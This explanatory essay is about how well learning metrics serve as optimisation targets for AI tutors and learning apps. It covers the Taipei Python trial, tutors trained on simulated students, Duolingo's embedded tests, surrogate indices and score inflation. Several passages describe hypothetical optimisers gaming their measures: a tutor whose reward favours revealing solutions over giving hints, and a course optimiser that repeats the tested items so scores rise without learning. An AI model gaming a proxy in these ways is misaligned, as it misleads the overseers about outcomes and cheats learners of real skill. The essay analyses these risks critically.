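Chung and colleagues tested their Python system in ten Taipei high schools from February to June 2025. All students watched the same videos and had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a substantial effort. They randomly gave each student either a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard within each module, or problems that the algorithm chose. A language model read the students' code and counted their serious attempts, ignoring changes such as extra spaces. The algorithm used this count to update its estimate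 of each student.

The final exam was on paper, without devices. Students took it within two weeks of the last module and about three months after the first, so it measured some retention. Students with the algorithm averaged 35.5 marks and the others 31.8. After adjustment for differences between the students, the effect was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28.

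This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers excluded 94 who did not take the exam, 29 they had flagged for cheating, and 154 final-year students, whose course was about half over before the algorithm started working. They excluded similar shares of both groups, which makes bias less likely. With the final-year students included, the effect falls to about 0.11 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The algorithm's late start makes excluding them defensible, but the evidence for a benefit is not strong.

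The gain is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, according to the paper. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students were volunteers taking a course that could strengthen their college applications, so the result may not apply to less motivated students.

### Did engagement cause the gain?

The trial attracted attention partly because engagement seemed to explain its result. Bailey (2026) writes in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, an American Enterprise Institute article, that the gains "were driven almost entirely by increased engagement". If so, engagement would be a good proxy for learning in this course.

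Students with the algorithm spent about three more minutes on each practice problem, which The Hechinger Report says added up to about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the other students spent. Both groups completed about the same number of problems.

The claim about causes comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Chung and colleagues estimated how much the algorithm increased practice time and how much higher students scored for each extra minute, then combined the two. The effect through practice time was 0.19 standard deviations, more than the total effect of 0.16 in this analysis. The effect through the number of attempts was 0.15.

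The researchers randomised which students got the algorithm, but not how long each student practised. Keen students may both practise more and score higher, which would make practice time look more effective than it is. The researchers calculated that the part of the algorithm's effect that passes through practice time or attempts would fall to zero if the unmeasured influences on engagement and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3. Motivation alone could plausibly produce a correlation that large. The researchers therefore caution that these estimates are not necessarily causal, which Bailey's article does not mention.

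Harder problems may also explain the extra time. The algorithm gave students harder problems on average, and these take more time and more attempts even if students are no more interested in them. In the simulations, the algorithm's problems had an average difficulty of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.8 for the fixed sequence.

Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation with data from their pilot study, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. Among 28 students, those with harder problems did not score significantly higher. But the estimated gain was 0.42 standard deviations per level of difficulty, nearly three times the trial's overall effect, and it missed significance because the sample was so small. A second analysis suggested that harder problems helped mainly students who already knew some Python, whereas beginners gained most in the trial. This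 difference supports the researchers' argument, but the same analysis implies that one extra level of difficulty raises experienced students' scores by 2.8 standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

The trial is better evidence that the algorithm's choices raised exam scores than that they did so by increasing engagement. A third group given equally hard problems in a fixed order would have helped to distinguish between the possible explanations. Even if longer practice did cause the gain, the algorithm wasn't rewarded for practice time. An algorithm rewarded for practice time could have found easier ways to increase it.

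### Language-model tutors rewarded for later success

Researchers have also begun to train language models on what a student can do after talking to them, instead of on which reply people prefer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) had a small model tutor a simulated student, played by another language model, through mathematics problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times. The reward combined the share of correct attempts with a penalty for bad teaching:

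reward = share solved afterwards − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the teaching, otherwise 0)

The judge, also a language model, checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. Suppose the simulated student solves the problem 60% of the time after good hints and 90% of the time after the tutor reveals the solution. If the penalty λ is 0.2, revealing the solution earns 0.7 and hints earn 0.6, so training would favour revealing it. If λ is 0.5, revealing the solution earns only 0.4, so training would favour hints. The designers' choice of λ therefore determines which behaviour the tutor learns.

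Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied this weight to produce tutors with different trade-offs between the student's success and the quality of teaching. Their small model was trained without human ratings and performed about as well on these measures as larger commercial models.

Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) generated several possible tutor replies at each point in a tutoring conversation and scored each one. One model predicted whether the student would answer the next question correctly after that reply, and GPT-4o graded the reply against a list of teaching principles. They then trained an open model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Its replies led to a higher predicted chance of a correct answer, with teaching quality similar to GPT-4o's.

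Both methods reward something closer to learning than a thumbs-up, but the simulated or predicted student becomes a new proxy. A language model that plays a struggling student may already know the mathematics, so reminding it of a formula could help it far more than it would help a child who has never understood the formula. The model also doesn't get bored, pretend to understand or forget the lesson within days. The tests come immediately, on the same problem or the next question, so a tutor can do well by helping with one answer. Neither group tested whether real students learned more.

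Training a system on a reward that includes learning can still mainly improve something else. Georgila, Core and colleagues (2019) trained a system that teaches interpersonal skills, using a reward that combined learning gains and learners' confidence. Learners became significantly more confident than those who used the other version of the system, but their learning gains did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest confidence may have had the most room to improve.

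### Tests inside lessons and after them

Real students' answers are better evidence than simulated ones, and an app can collect many of them without organising an exam. Duolingo uses a weighted count of minutes for its daily decisions, but it has also built tests into its courses. *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale*, by Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, describes two kinds of these tests.

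Some courses ended each unit with the Checkpoint Quiz. Seven of its 15 questions covered the unit the learner had just finished, and seven covered the next one. Those last seven appeared again at the end of the next unit, so the company could compare the learner's answers to the same questions before and after the teaching. Learners got no corrections or grade, and the questions appeared nowhere else in the course, which made it hard to learn the answers in advance.

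Review Exercises were quicker to collect. The app added one exercise from either three or five topics earlier to randomly selected lessons. This produced about ten times as much data and covered every course, but the exercises were ordinary course material that no expert had checked as test questions. A learner might remember a particular sentence without being able to form a similar one. The time between studying a topic and reviewing it also varied, because a fast learner can finish five topics in a weekend while a slow one may need a month.

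The company used these exercises to check whether repeating a lesson at a higher level helps. Learners who repeat lessons may differ in motivation from those who don't, so Portnoff and colleagues compared learners who were partway through a level and had all chosen to repeat lessons. Some had just repeated the lesson that the exercise came from, while others had repeated only the lesson before it. This comparison removes much of the difference in motivation. They conclude that repetition at higher levels improves later answers.

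Both kinds of test cover only people who still use the app. A delayed test on a random sample can also cover those who have quit, if enough of them respond.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the 5% level, a company needs about 16/d² completed tests for each version. That is 1,600 for a difference of 0.1 and 6,400 for 0.05. If one person in five responds, testing two versions for a difference of 0.1 takes about 16,000 invitations, which is feasible for an app with millions of users but not for a start-up or a single school. Paying people to take the test would raise the response rate, but the company would still have to check that similar people responded in both groups.

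### Predicting later results from early ones

The surrogate index, a method that the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed, uses early measures to predict the result of a delayed test. It starts with older data on people for whom both early measures and the later outcome are available. From these data, researchers estimate a formula that predicts the outcome:

predicted later score = b₀ + b₁ × practice score + b₂ × unaided quiz score + …

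In a new experiment, researchers apply the formula to each group's early measures and compare the average predictions. Using several measures can work better than using one, because a change may affect the outcome in several ways.

The key condition is that the change affects the later outcome only through the early measures in the formula. The formula must also hold for the new group as it did for the old one. A correlation between early and later results does not guarantee either condition.

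The Turkish trial of AI help in mathematics shows how a proxy can predict the wrong sign for an effect. Suppose earlier students had worked without AI, and each extra percentage point in practice had gone with an extra half point on the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points, so a formula based on practice scores would predict an exam gain of about 6.9 points, but exam scores fell by 5.4 points. The chatbot violated the condition because it also changed how much of the work students did themselves.

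The older data come from before the chatbot, so they can't show how much weight an index should give to the number of times students asked it for an answer. An index is therefore least reliable for the newest kinds of change. A short unaided quiz is a better early measure than practice scores because it at least excludes the chatbot's direct help. Occasional delayed tests can show whether the index still works.

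### When the test becomes the target

Campbell's warning about achievement tests applies to any learning measure that an optimiser pursues. In the early 1990s, for example, Kentucky introduced new tests and rewarded or penalised schools based on the results. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Over the same period, Kentucky fourth-graders' reading scores did not improve on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a separate test with no consequences for schools. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has used this comparison to argue that much of the rise was score inflation, a gain in scores without a matching gain in knowledge.

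Some of the difference could reflect skills that only the state test covered, but probably not all of it, because children whose reading had improved so much should have done at least somewhat better on another reading test.

Software could inflate scores without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a course teaches 500 words and always tests the same 20. A learner who knows half the words will get about ten right. If an algorithm tries many versions of the course and keeps those with the best test results, it will favour any version that happens to repeat the 20 tested words. The learner may then get all 20 right but know only 260 of the 500 words. Drawing new questions from the whole course each time would prevent this, because a version could then raise the expected score only by teaching more of the words.

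Using new questions on a test doesn't show whether learners gained skills the test leaves out. Duolingo compared two ways of teaching the Spanish past tense. Accuracy rose from 36% to 86% with lessons that covered only this grammar, and from 40% to 54% with regular lessons that mixed it with vocabulary on a theme such as travel. This is strong evidence that the grammar lessons taught the past tense better. But the reported test covered only grammar, so it didn't measure any vocabulary learners gained from the regular lessons. A company that chose all its lessons by such tests could end up with learners who conjugate well but don't know enough words to say much.

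### What each remedy catches and costs

Since every measure of learning has gaps, designers usually need additional safeguards. The main ones catch different problems.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | A gain on one measure that comes with a loss on another | Anything that none of them measures | Deciding how to weigh them |
| A minimum limit on learning | Changes that clearly lower test scores | Small losses that add up | Thousands of delayed tests |
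| People inspecting the results | Absurd, broken or incorrect material | Lessons that look good but teach little | Experts' time |
| A separate audit test | Teaching to the usual test | Skills that neither test covers | New questions and more testing |

Using several metrics is the easiest option when the software already records them. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* evaluated a scheduling algorithm on learning gains, number of assignments and drop-out, and found that it did well against two alternatives when all three were considered together. Measuring drop-out is useful because an algorithm could otherwise raise average scores by driving weak students away. But a company that combines the measures into one score has to decide how much weight to give drop-out relative to learning, and an optimiser will then improve whichever measure is easiest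 to change.

A company can avoid this exchange by pursuing minutes of use but rejecting any version in which learning falls below a fixed level. In the earlier model of an app's difficulty, maximising minutes alone led to trivial exercises and no learning. If learning must stay at 15 units or more, the same goal leads to a difficulty of about 0.35. Users then stay for 16.5 minutes and learn as much as they did in 15 minutes at a difficulty of 0.5. The limit prevents the worst result, although users would learn most at a difficulty of 0.42.

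In practice, how well the limit works depends on the test used to apply it. If a company accepts any change whose estimated loss is under 0.05 standard deviations, twenty changes that each lose 0.04 would pass, and together they would reduce learning by 0.8 standard deviations. The company could catch this by keeping a small random group on the original version and comparing everyone else with that group on a delayed test. But it would have to maintain the old version, and the people in that group would miss any improvements.

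Human inspection can find problems without a test. Someone who had looked at the number-line game would have spotted the enormous submarine long before the results of a delayed test came in. Inspection also works for material that software writes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors checked every message that an AI model drafted for pupils on a mathematics platform, and revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. In this trial of 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Because tutors supervised the model, the result doesn't show how it would do alone.

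Checking every message also uses up much of the time that an AI tutor is meant to save. Checking a random sample takes less time but will miss most rare errors. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads 200 replies has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Even careful reviewers can misjudge how much a lesson teaches, as the experts who ranked AI tutors' lesson plans may have done. Inspection therefore works best for faults that a person can recognise on sight.
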